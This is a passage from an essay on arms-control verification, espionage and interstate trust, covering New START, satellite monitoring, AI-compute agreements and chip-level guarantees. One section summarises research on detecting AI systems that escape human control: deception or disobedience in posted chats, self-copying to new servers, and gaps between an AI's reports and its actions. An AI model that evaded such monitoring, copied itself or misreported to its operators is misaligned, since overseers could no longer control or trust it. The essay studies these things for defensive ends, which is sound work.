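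AI makes it harder to limit what a monitor learns. An escort can keep an inspector out of a room but can't control what a satellite photographs. A program that counts the bombers at an air base could also record how often each one flies and how long repairs take. Daley adds that a state deciding what to reveal has to consider what better software might later infer from the stored data. AI also helps cheaters design decoys and disguises.

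The effect therefore differs by weapon. Silo locations are already known, so an attacker learns little new from a count of them. Missile trucks survive by hiding, and a system good enough to count all of them in the field would be nearly good enough to guide an attack on them. Verification needs only the number of launchers, but modern monitoring tends to reveal their locations too.

### Nuclear arms control after New START

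New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 and stopped sharing data, and the United States responded in kind. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that this left long-range nuclear weapons without a treaty cap for the first time since 1972.

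Lewis and Stein (2026) discuss a reported handshake deal in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, under which neither the United States nor Russia would do anything drastic for six months. When the six months ended in August, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that there was no dialogue. Moscow had offered to keep the old limits, while Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. In September, a Kremlin spokesman complained that the talks were overdue, as quoted in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026).

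In November, Russia and its military allies regretted that nobody had accepted the offer, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026). A week later, Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026) reported on the same site that Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin had agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks. This shared aim is not yet a limit that anyone could verify. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) considers a buildup by all three countries almost inevitable in the near term.

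For three years after Russia suspended New START, the United States monitored Russian compliance without inspections. In January 2025 the State Department concluded "with high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in any large-scale activity above the treaty's limits, though it may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during 2024. Morić and Korda (2025), in *Inspections without Inspectors*, take this as evidence that remote monitoring can catch significant violations for at least two years after inspections stop.

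The evidence is weaker than it looks because it shows only that American officials were confident, and nobody has been able to check whether they were right. The officials used classified satellites and other secret intelligence, which open-source researchers do not have. They also had records from more than a decade of data exchanges and inspections, which go out of date.

### What satellites can count

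Morić and Korda propose an agreement that would keep New START's limits without sending anyone to a missile base. Each side would share data and help the other's satellites, an approach they call "cooperative technical means".

| Weapon | What satellites can show | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles in silos | New silos under construction | Whether a closed silo holds a missile |
| Missiles on trucks | Launchers in their garrisons | Launchers hidden elsewhere |
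| Missile submarines | Submarines in port | The number of warheads on each missile |
| Bombers | The number and type at each base | Which weapons are in the bunkers nearby |
| Stored warheads | Traffic around the storage site | The number of warheads inside |

Missile silos are the easiest to count. Digging a silo for an American Minuteman missile produced about 1,100 cubic meters of earth, and the builders of China's silo fields put domes over the sites but still could not hide the digging. Submarines, bombers and mobile launchers come from a few large factories in widely known locations, so satellites can monitor the factory doors.

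A country could show whether a launcher is loaded by opening a silo or a submarine's hatches while a satellite passes overhead. Commercial satellite pictures may not be sharp enough for this. In one picture with a resolution of 30 centimeters, Morić and Korda could see five bumps inside a submarine's open missile tubes but could not tell whether they were missile canisters or protective seals. American spy satellites take sharper pictures. After President Trump posted a secret photograph of an Iranian launch site in 2019, outside analysts worked out that the satellite that took it could resolve details of about 10 centimeters.

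Warheads are the hardest item to count. The United States has 400 deployed land-based missiles with one warhead each. About half could carry three, which would raise the total to about 800 without changing how the silos look from above. Submarines and bombers could add even more. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that as many as 800 nuclear weapons are available for American bombers. Crews could load the hundreds stored at bomber bases within days or weeks.

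Morić and Korda suggest that each side could uncover the tips of some missiles so that satellites could photograph them. The pictures would give an upper bound on the number of warheads but could not show which ones were real. The alternative is a counting rule, such as New START's, which counted every bomber as one warhead. A counting rule makes a limit easy to verify, but the limit then applies to something other than the actual number of weapons.

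One proposal is to paint unique codes on mobile launchers. The codes would stop a state from showing the same truck at two bases, but they might also help an attacker follow a particular truck out of its garrison. Covering the codes whenever the trucks leave would reduce that risk.

Commercial satellite images have a clear advantage over secret ones because a government can publish them to accuse a violator without revealing how good its own satellites are. But most of the leading companies are Western, and the US government has persuaded some of them to withhold images of the Middle East. Russia and China would have good reason to doubt evidence that American officials could cut off.

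Remote monitoring suits an agreement that limits launchers or only aims to give early warning of a large buildup. It cannot support a low limit on warheads, where a small hidden stock would matter most.

### Agreements on AI

Several proposals would apply the same methods to AI. Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would have to declare in advance any training run that uses more than a set amount of computation. Developers train a model by running data through thousands of specialized chips, often for months. Satellites and utility records can reveal the buildings, cooling and heavy electricity use that the chips require.

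A data center training a declared model looks the same from outside as one training an undeclared model, answering customers' questions or analyzing intelligence. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain in *Dual Use Deception* that arms control agreements are easier when a technology's military version looks different from its civilian one and the technology is not integrated into the rest of the economy. Missile silos meet both conditions. Daley cites their example of biotechnology, which meets neither, since a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. AI data centers fall somewhere between silos and biotechnology.

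An inspector who wanted to know what a country's computers were running would ask for records of its chips, their use and the traffic between them. Those records would also show how fast the country could expand its computing and how its best laboratory works. Daley expects a vicious circle in which a state restricts access because it fears spying, the restrictions leave doubt, and opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand even more access.

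The limit would also become less useful over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, and a model can gain abilities after training by using more computation on each answer. Daley therefore sees training runs as a useful early warning for now but not as a good permanent measure. The evidence works as a warning only if it arrives early, because a developer can copy a finished model in minutes.

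Daley's main remedy is what he calls filterability. A monitoring system should report only whether a state is complying, and the inspected state should be able to check what the system collected. The factory sensor of the 1980s did a simple version of this. He says it remains conjecture whether anyone can do the same for AI against a hostile state.

### Guarantees built into chips

The most ambitious proposal would build monitoring into the hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a small extra processor attached to each AI chip, inside a casing that disables the device if someone tampers with it. The processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had done without revealing the data or the model, and could block work that broke agreed rules.

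Rival states would first have to trust the device's design. Each would worry that the other had hidden a weakness in it, as many people suspect the US National Security Agency of doing with two encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the rivals design the device together and justify every choice, or that each bloc supply its own processor, with the device shutting down if their outputs differ.

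An international body would then oversee the factories, keep a register of chips and take apart a random sample of finished devices. Testing one device in 1,000 gives a 63 percent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 altered devices. By the earlier threshold of 25 percent, sampling alone would deter a cheater who needed at least 288 altered devices. If only one device were altered, the chance of catching it would be just 0.1 percent. Secretly training a large model takes thousands of chips, so sampling suits that problem well. Stealing a finished model might take only one compromised device, so other defenses would have to prevent it.

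The scheme also has to deal with chips already sold without the processor. Someone would have to register them and make sure nobody was gathering unregistered ones in a hidden data center. Aarne and Petrie expect national intelligence agencies to search for violations and report them to the international body, as they do with nuclear programs.

### Insiders and spies

People inside a project can reveal things that satellites cannot detect. Proposals for AI agreements often include protection or rewards for employees who report violations. As with the fake consulting sites, the risk of exposure grows with the number of people involved. If each person who knew about a secret training run had a 1 percent chance of reporting it, 29 people would be enough to raise the chance of exposure above the 25 percent threshold.

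The calculation overstates how well the method works, for two reasons. AI now does much of the programming in leading laboratories, so a secret project may need fewer people than it would have a few years ago. An employee is also probably far more likely to report a secret project in a country with a free press than in one that treats reporting as treason. An agreement that relied on whistleblowers would therefore reveal more about open states than closed ones, and a closed state's rivals would have to recruit its employees as sources instead.

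Recruiting spies to verify an agreement raises the same problem as in Iraq. An engineer who can confirm that a laboratory is obeying the limits can usually also steal its methods, and the laboratory's government cannot know that the spy is interested only in compliance. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 role-playing games in which teams played governments and AI companies. Theft of models or research secrets was among the most common events across the games, and deception was common even after players had agreed to slow down. The findings are the recollections of three people who ran the games, so they show what players found tempting but cannot predict what governments will do.

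DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* that former officials told a House committee in July that American agencies had not kept pace with Chinese efforts to steal technology.

### Open-source detection of AI loss of control

An agreement might also require states to report AI systems that escape human control. Such a system would endanger everyone, and its owner might not notice the escape or might be too embarrassed to report it. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) examines whether outsiders could find one from open sources. It draws on interviews with 14 experts, lists 12 kinds of trace and recommends three methods above the rest.

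One way to detect AI misbehavior is to collect conversations that users have posted online and look for deception or disobedience by the AI. A British group, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, has documented hundreds of incidents this way. Another is to search public internet records for AI systems making unexpected connections or copying themselves to new servers. A third is to compare a system's reports to its operators with its actions.

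Bollinger and colleagues conclude that open-source methods are "complementary, not primary" and cannot detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence. They rate the first method as highly feasible but say it would be hard to find a system that copies itself without access that only regulators could get. The interviewees were most confident in monitoring traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most capable models, but those companies are best placed to see it. A system running entirely on its owner's computers would leave much less for outsiders to find. When the paper came out in June 2026, nobody had tested the methods on a confirmed case.

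Open-source monitoring still has a use that secret intelligence lacks, because researchers outside governments and AI companies can do it and publish the results. A government that distrusts a rival's spies can then examine the evidence for itself.

### Espionage as a substitute for agreement

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence that could begin without an agreement. They expect states to see a rival's attempt to build AI far beyond human ability as a threat to their survival, whether the rival controls the AI or loses control of it. Each state would therefore spy on its rivals' projects and sabotage any that looked likely to succeed, and the expectation of sabotage would deter every state from trying. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's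 mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the relationship between the leading AI powers.

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a ladder of escalation that begins with spying and moves to covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, and finally physical attacks on data centers or power plants. It describes the spying as easy, since a single unknown flaw in a company's phones or messaging software could expose the company's plans to a foreign intelligence service.

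Stealing a company's messages is easier than interpreting them. Nuclear deterrence depends on an event that nobody can mistake, but an AI project approaches a dangerous level gradually, and its own developers may disagree about how close they are. A spy service that sets its threshold for acting too high will miss dangerous projects, while one that sets it too low will sabotage ordinary ones. If a state expects to be punished even when it holds back, it has less reason to hold back.

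Covert sabotage is also a poor warning. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang note that training runs often fail on their own, which would hide an attack. A laboratory that blames a software fault will repair it and carry on. Hendrycks and his coauthors do want each state to publicize its readiness to attack, but a rival would still have to guess which of its failures were deliberate. In games run by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the losing side of an AI race often turned to military force to stop the winner. That supports the prediction that states will act to stop a rival, but it gives little reason to expect the result to be stable.

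The plan's defenders can reply that an imperfect threat may be better than none while no agreement exists. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also intend the threat to lead to verification, since a state that fears sabotage has a reason to let others confirm that its data centers are doing harmless work. They suggest that AI could carry out the inspection by reading a laboratory's code and records on site and disclosing only whether the laboratory was complying.

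An inspector of that kind would come close to the one in Coe and Vaynman's result, which reveals only whether a state is complying and so makes an agreement possible however great the temptation to cheat. Both governments would have to be sure that nobody had tampered with the inspector's software, that a laboratory that had studied it could not fool it, and that its hardware had no back door. Checking the inspector raises the same problems as checking the laboratory, but the inspector contains no secrets of its own, so the two sides could examine it together for as long as they liked.

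## Trust between states

Satellites and inspectors can show a government what a rival is doing now. The government still has to decide how far to trust the rival about activities that satellites and inspectors cannot detect, and about what the rival will do in the future.

### Trust and confidence

Trusting a state means expecting it to behave well and, for that reason, accepting that it could harm you. *Trust or verification?* (Wheeler, Baker and Considine, 2016) draws this definition from psychologists and the moral philosopher Annette Baier. Confidence based on monitoring is different. A government that expects a rival to keep a treaty because satellites would catch a violation is relying on the satellites and on the rival's fear of being caught. It trusts the rival only to the extent that it would still expect compliance if the satellites failed.

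American officials have usually treated verification as a substitute for trust, as the Obama administration did when it defended the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Wheeler and colleagues argue that intrusive verification itself requires some trust, because letting inspectors in makes a state vulnerable. Their example is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. Before the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev could accept inspectors, he had to believe that Ronald Reagan would not take advantage of him. At their first summit, in Geneva in 1985, the two men pledged not to seek military superiority, and Gorbachev came away thinking that he could work with Reagan.

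Wheeler and colleagues argue that Gorbachev's change of view about Reagan was necessary for the treaty but not sufficient. One case cannot prove that, and Coe and Vaynman attribute the breakthrough to a redesign that made the inspections reveal less. Both accounts may be right, since the redesign reduced what Gorbachev had to risk and his opinion of Reagan affected how much risk he would take.

### The assurance game

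In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd defines trust as the belief that the other side is trustworthy, meaning that it would rather return cooperation than exploit it. He analyzes trust with a form of the assurance game, in which two governments choose at the same time whether to cooperate.

| Its own choice | Other side cooperates | Other side does not |
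|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Do not cooperate | 2 | 1 |

The best result is cooperation by both, and the worst is to cooperate alone. An untrustworthy government would rather exploit a partner than cooperate with it, so it never cooperates. Let t be the probability that the other side is trustworthy and will cooperate. Cooperating is then worth 3t on average, and refusing is worth 2t + (1 − t), or 1 + t. Cooperation pays when:

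3t > 1 + t, which means t > 1/2

Now suppose that monitoring gives early warning of bad faith, so that the exploited side can limit the damage and gets 0.5 instead of 0. Cooperation then pays when:

3t + 0.5 × (1 − t) > 1 + t, which means t > 1/3

A government that puts the chance of its rival's good faith at 40 percent would refuse to cooperate without monitoring but agree to cooperate with it, even though it trusts the rival no more than before. The level of trust a government needs before it cooperates depends on how much it loses if it is cheated, whereas the detection threshold for arms agreements depends on whether the rival will be tempted to cheat.

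Two trustworthy governments that each put the other's good faith at 40 percent will both refuse to cooperate, and each will get a payoff of 1 instead of 3. Kydd argues that they can show their good faith through a gesture that an exploitative state would find too risky to make, such as Gorbachev's unilateral withdrawals from Eastern Europe. If trustworthy states make a certain gesture 90 percent of the time and exploitative ones 30 percent of the time, seeing it should raise the estimate from 40 to 67 percent. If exploitative states make it 80 percent of the time, the estimate rises only to 43 percent.

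Beijing's caution toward Washington fits this logic. Hass (2026) writes in *Why Beijing isn’t taking the bait with Trump* that President Trump has made notable conciliatory gestures toward China while his administration has taken competitive actions, and that Chinese leaders remain on guard.

Monitoring can also make good conduct less informative. An exploitative state that knows it is being watched may behave as a trustworthy one would, so years of compliance under close surveillance are weak evidence of how a state would behave unobserved. *Terms of Trust*, a philosophical study, makes the related argument that guarantees, incentives and sanctions may hinder trust. This may not matter to governments that only want an agreement to hold, because cooperation is worth as much to them under surveillance as without it.

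### The disclosures before Russia's 2022 invasion

Visibility can help governments persuade friends as well as judge rivals. In the months before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and Britain published intelligence about its plans. Jones (2026) writes in *Out of the Shadows* that the aim was to deter the invasion or at least disrupt it. Commercial satellite images of troops gathering at the border let anyone check part of the published intelligence.

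The disclosures did not deter Russia. A month after the invasion, Riemer (2022) judged in *Intelligence and the War in Ukraine* that they had nevertheless helped unite Western countries by clearly marking Vladimir Putin as the aggressor. CSIS adds that they discredited Russian pretexts in advance. RUSI's *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal* agrees that they countered disinformation but warns against overstating their importance.

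Before the invasion, though, European intelligence services refused to believe that a full-scale war was coming, according to a Taipei Times (2026) account based on interviews with more than 100 officials and other insiders. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave by road. Satellite pictures proved that the troops were there, but the dispute was about what Putin meant to do with them, and on that question the allies had to trust Washington and London.

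In an opinion article, *America lied about the Iraq war. Then they weren’t believed about Ukraine*, Bayoumi (2026) argues that American and British claims about Iraq's weapons in 2003 made Washington's warnings about Ukraine less credible. Suppose an ally thought that an invasion had a 20 percent chance, and that Washington would warn of a real one 80 percent of the time. If the ally thought Washington would issue a false warning 5 percent of the time when no invasion was coming, a warning should have raised its estimate to 80 percent. If it remembered Iraq and put the rate of false warnings at 40 percent, the same warning should have raised its estimate to only 33 percent.

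Distrust was not the only obstacle, and some of the doubt was justified. The CIA and MI6 wrongly expected Russia to win quickly. But the invasion showed that their central warning was right, so the next one should carry more weight. A government cannot count on gaining credibility this way, because a warning that prevents an attack also prevents the event that would have confirmed it. If Putin had called off the attack after the disclosures, many Europeans would have concluded that he never planned one.

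### Hypocrisy

Henry Farrell and Martha Finnemore argued in *The End of Hypocrisy*, a 2013 article in *Foreign Affairs*, that leaks hurt the United States mainly by making it harder to get away with violating its stated principles. Few of the secrets that Edward Snowden revealed that year surprised other governments. Leaders had quietly put up with American spying as long as nobody had to acknowledge it publicly, an arrangement similar to implausible deniability in covert action. Once newspapers published documents, those leaders had to answer to their own voters. Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, called off a state visit to Washington, and the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, complained publicly about reports that the Americans had monitored her phone.

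Open-source intelligence makes such embarrassments more common, because an outsider with purchased data can now document what once took an insider with stolen files. But exposure need not reduce trust. Most governments already expect their rivals to spy, so learning about one more operation should barely change their estimate of t, while proof that a state has broken a specific promise should change it much more.

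Exposure can also lead a government to bring its conduct closer to its principles, which is one of two remedies that Farrell and Finnemore consider. In January 2014 President Obama issued a directive that restricted American signals intelligence and banned collecting foreign companies' secrets to give American firms a commercial advantage. The other remedy is to talk less about principles, and the United States seems to have moved in that direction since.

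### Fakes and denial

Convincing AI fakes make it easier for a government to escape embarrassment by claiming that real evidence is fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the "liar's dividend". Russia used the tactic in April 2022, when it claimed that Ukraine had staged the killing of civilians in Bucha, although its denial did not depend on AI. The New York Times compared satellite images with later videos and showed that bodies had been lying in the street while Russian troops still held the town, but Russia did not change its story.

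The best experimental evidence concerns politicians. *The Liar's Dividend*, by Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, reports five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who falsely dismissed a scandal as misinformation regained some support among people who had read about it, but mostly not among people who had seen a video. The experiments ran from 2020 to 2022, before convincing AI-generated video was widely available, so such denials may now work better against video.

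People are poor at spotting fakes. A 2024 review by Alexander Diel and colleagues, *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, combined the results of 56 papers and found that people were right about 55 percent of the time, which was not reliably better than guessing. Software does much better in the laboratory than on material from the internet. *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, published in 2025 by Nuria Chandra and colleagues, tested detectors on fakes and genuine files that people had shared online in 2024. Leading open-source detectors scored 45 to 50 percent lower on the standard measure than they had on older tests. Commercial video detectors did better but did not match human forensic analysts. Both generators and detectors have improved since, and these results do not show which is ahead in late 2026.

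Even a good detector leaves room for denial. Suppose each of ten programs wrongly calls a genuine video fake 5 percent of the time, and that their mistakes are unrelated. The chance that at least one of them will do so is:

1 − 0.95^10 = 40%

A government accused of a massacre can run the video through ten programs that detect fakes and publish only the result it likes. To judge that result, observers would need to know how many programs the government had tried.

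Cameras and satellite companies can attach a digital signature when they record a picture, so that anyone can check the file for later changes. A signature is useful only to people who trust the company that holds the key, and most genuine pictures from war zones come from ordinary phones and have no signature. For now, the strongest defense against fakes is agreement between independent sources, as in Bucha, where satellites and people on the ground had recorded the same bodies. Genuine evidence can also mislead, and CSIS warns that people can select data to fit nearly any narrative.

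### The unwritten rules of espionage

Nearly every country punishes spying against itself, but no general treaty forbids it in peacetime. Governments have instead developed customs that keep a spy case from damaging the rest of their relations.

One custom is expelling diplomats. The 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations lets a government do this without giving a reason, and the other side usually expels a similar number, which lets it retaliate without prolonging the dispute. After Oleg Gordievsky escaped to Britain in 1985, London expelled 31 Soviet officials and journalists, and Moscow expelled 31 Britons.

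Governments also swap prisoners. In July 2010 the United States handed over ten Russians who had been living there undercover, and Russia released four prisoners, including Sergei Skripal. Swaps assure officers and sources that their service will try to get them back. Swaps work only if both sides leave released spies alone. The poisoning of Skripal in 2018 broke that custom, which helps explain why the reaction was so strong.

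Intelligence services usually stay silent about each other's spying, but they can still send signals. Foreign Policy's *China Used Stolen Data to Expose CIA Operatives in Africa and Europe* reports that Chinese surveillance of CIA officers was sometimes so obvious that American officials thought Beijing wanted them to know it had identified the officers. Governments also hold back when they have something to lose. In December 2025 the United States paused plans for sanctions over Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American phone companies, because officials feared the sanctions would jeopardize a trade deal, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

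These customs do not bind independent investigators, and neither does tacit collusion over covert operations. A government also cannot expel its own citizen, so if he is hired through Telegram to commit arson at home, it has to put him on trial, which makes the evidence public.

Prisoner swaps have changed too. In August 2024 Russia and several Western countries exchanged 24 people. Russia got back Vadim Krasikov, whom a German court had convicted of murdering a Chechen exile in Berlin. It released Evan Gershkovich, an American reporter it had convicted of spying, a charge that his newspaper and the US government said was false. If a state can get a convicted murderer back by releasing a reporter, it has a reason to arrest more reporters.

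### The CIA's avowal of September 2026

Governments can also speak openly about their own spying, as CIA deputy director Michael Ellis did on September 8, 2026, in the speech that called for different intelligence targets. According to *Η CIA αλλάζει στόχο* (Νιάκα, 2026), a Greek report on the speech, he argued that Chinese companies in fields such as AI, semiconductors and biotechnology can be legitimate targets, partly because the line between the state and business is less clear in China. *CIA seeks to use all aspects of spying against China* (Global Times, 2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, notes that The New York Times called such openness "rare".

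Three days later China's commerce ministry expressed "grave concerns" and accused Washington of "bandit logic", as Xinhua's *China slams U.S. espionage against Chinese enterprises* (2026) reports. The ministry threatened to use China's Counter-Espionage Law to protect Chinese companies. Its full Chinese statement also accused Washington of hypocrisy, citing the limit on commercial spying in Obama's 2014 directive and a 2022 executive order that repeated it.

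Whether Ellis's position breaks that limit depends on who benefits from the information. The directive bans collecting companies' secrets to give American firms a commercial advantage but allows it for national security, an exception the ministry left out. AFCEA's *CIA Deputy Director* reports that Ellis described success as giving "the president and other policymakers" an advantage in the economic competition, and that goal fits the exception. But Axios' *Tech race with China is top intel priority, deputy CIA director says* (2025) reports that he had earlier described the priority as helping American companies keep "a decisive technological advantage". A CIA report on a Chinese chipmaker could serve both purposes, and outsiders cannot see who reads it.

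In 2015 the United States and China agreed not to steal trade secrets by hacking for commercial gain. In *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, Lohn (2026) told an American commission in April that he now hears less optimism about Chinese restraint.

Trump has been blunter than Ellis. After meeting Xi Jinping in May, he said, "We spy like hell on them, too", according to Latin Times' *Trump Acknowledges US Cyber Operations Against China*. In November he added, "I think we spy better than they do", according to ChinaTechNews' *'We Spy Better Than China'* (2026).

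Admitting to spying removes the charge of hypocrisy, but it may strain relations with allies, whom Washington has long urged to treat Chinese espionage as a special threat. Sue Gordon, a former deputy head of the American intelligence community, rejected the idea that American and Chinese spying are the same and said that to allies, "It's like we've changed sides," according to Raw Story's *'Like we've changed sides'*.

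Ellis's speech seems to have had little effect on relations with China. CNA's *China slams 'bandit' CIA after economic espionage remarks* (2026) reported that it had raised tensions before a planned leaders' meeting, but Trump and Xi held talks in Shenzhen in November that produced a shared statement on nuclear risks. The two sides still did not trust each other. The Jerusalem Post's *Air Force One journalists required to surrender phones over espionage fears* reports that officials told reporters traveling with Trump to seal the phones they had used in China inside signal-blocking bags. The exchange may matter more to employees of Chinese companies who have American contacts, because the ministry threatened spies, and China's security services have yet to find those spies among these employees.

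### Who bears the suspicion

An officer under non-official cover relies on people's trust in a real profession. If counterintelligence officers expose the cover, the service loses one officer, but everyone who honestly does that job attracts more suspicion. In 2022 Norway arrested a man who had been working at the University of Tromsø as a Brazilian researcher, and said he was a Russian spy. Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer whom an American jury convicted in 2021, arranged for a GE Aviation engineer to be invited to speak at a Chinese university. Cases like these make genuine visiting researchers and invitations a little more suspect.

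The clearest evidence of such harm comes from medicine. In 2011 the CIA used a vaccination campaign in Pakistan as cover while it looked for Osama bin Laden. After newspapers revealed this, the Taliban used it to discredit vaccination. *In Vaccines We Trust?*, by Monica Martinez-Bravo and Andreas Stegmann, found that vaccination rates fell further in districts where Islamist parties had more support. The White House said in 2014 that the CIA would no longer use vaccination programs in its operations, but no comparable public promise protects consultants or job recruiters.

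When states distrust each other, travelers can be detained. In December 2018 China detained two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor, days after Canada arrested an executive of the Chinese company Huawei. It released them in 2021 when the executive went home. In July 2023 China widened its Counter-Espionage Law to cover documents and data related to national security, without defining them precisely. A Japanese employee of the drug company Astellas, detained in March 2023 as he was about to fly home, was sentenced in 2025 to three and a half years in prison. The authorities published so little evidence that other business travelers cannot tell what conduct to avoid.

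In the United States, the Justice Department's China Initiative (2018 to 2022) set out to prosecute economic espionage but also charged academics with failing to disclose Chinese ties. MIT Technology Review found that nearly 90 percent of the more than 140 defendants were of Chinese heritage. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an MIT engineer, after a year. The department ended the program after a review that found no evidence of bias but acknowledged that the program had created a harmful perception of it. In *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. About 42 percent were afraid to conduct research, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. People with strong views may have been more likely to answer.

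A foreign intelligence service may try to recruit members of a diaspora or put pressure on their relatives, and the members' own government may suspect them for that reason.

### The case for screening

Screening addresses a real threat. Feith notes in *New Counterintelligence Map* that much of America's most important technology now sits in private AI laboratories, chip factories and start-ups, which lack the defenses of a weapons program. The head of MI5, the British security service, has given a similar warning about universities, according to the Hoover Institution. Tromblay (2025) considers insiders the most damaging channel for Chinese economic espionage and describes talent programs that turn engineers at American firms into sources of trade secrets. Not all the cases are weak. The Spectator's *America has a serious Chinese spying problem* (2026) reports that the mayor of Arcadia,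 a city in southern California, agreed in May to plead guilty to acting illegally on China's behalf.

Screening works better when it focuses on people with access to secrets, because spies are more concentrated among them, as they are among an embassy's contacts. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 visiting researchers are spies, 8 of them among the 500 in sensitive laboratories, and that a check flags 90 percent of spies and 5 percent of everyone else. Checking only the researchers in those laboratories would flag about 25 innocent people instead of 500. It would miss the two spies elsewhere, and an intelligence service that learned the rule might place people in neighboring laboratories first. Nationality is a poor substitute for access because services can use people of any origin or give them false identities, as Russia did with officers who posed as Brazilians.

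Broad suspicion can also make spies harder to catch. The FBI learned of the fake consulting firms from people who came forward. If fear of becoming a suspect cut each person's chance of reporting an approach from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, the chance of at least one report from 100 approaches would fall from 63 to 39 percent.
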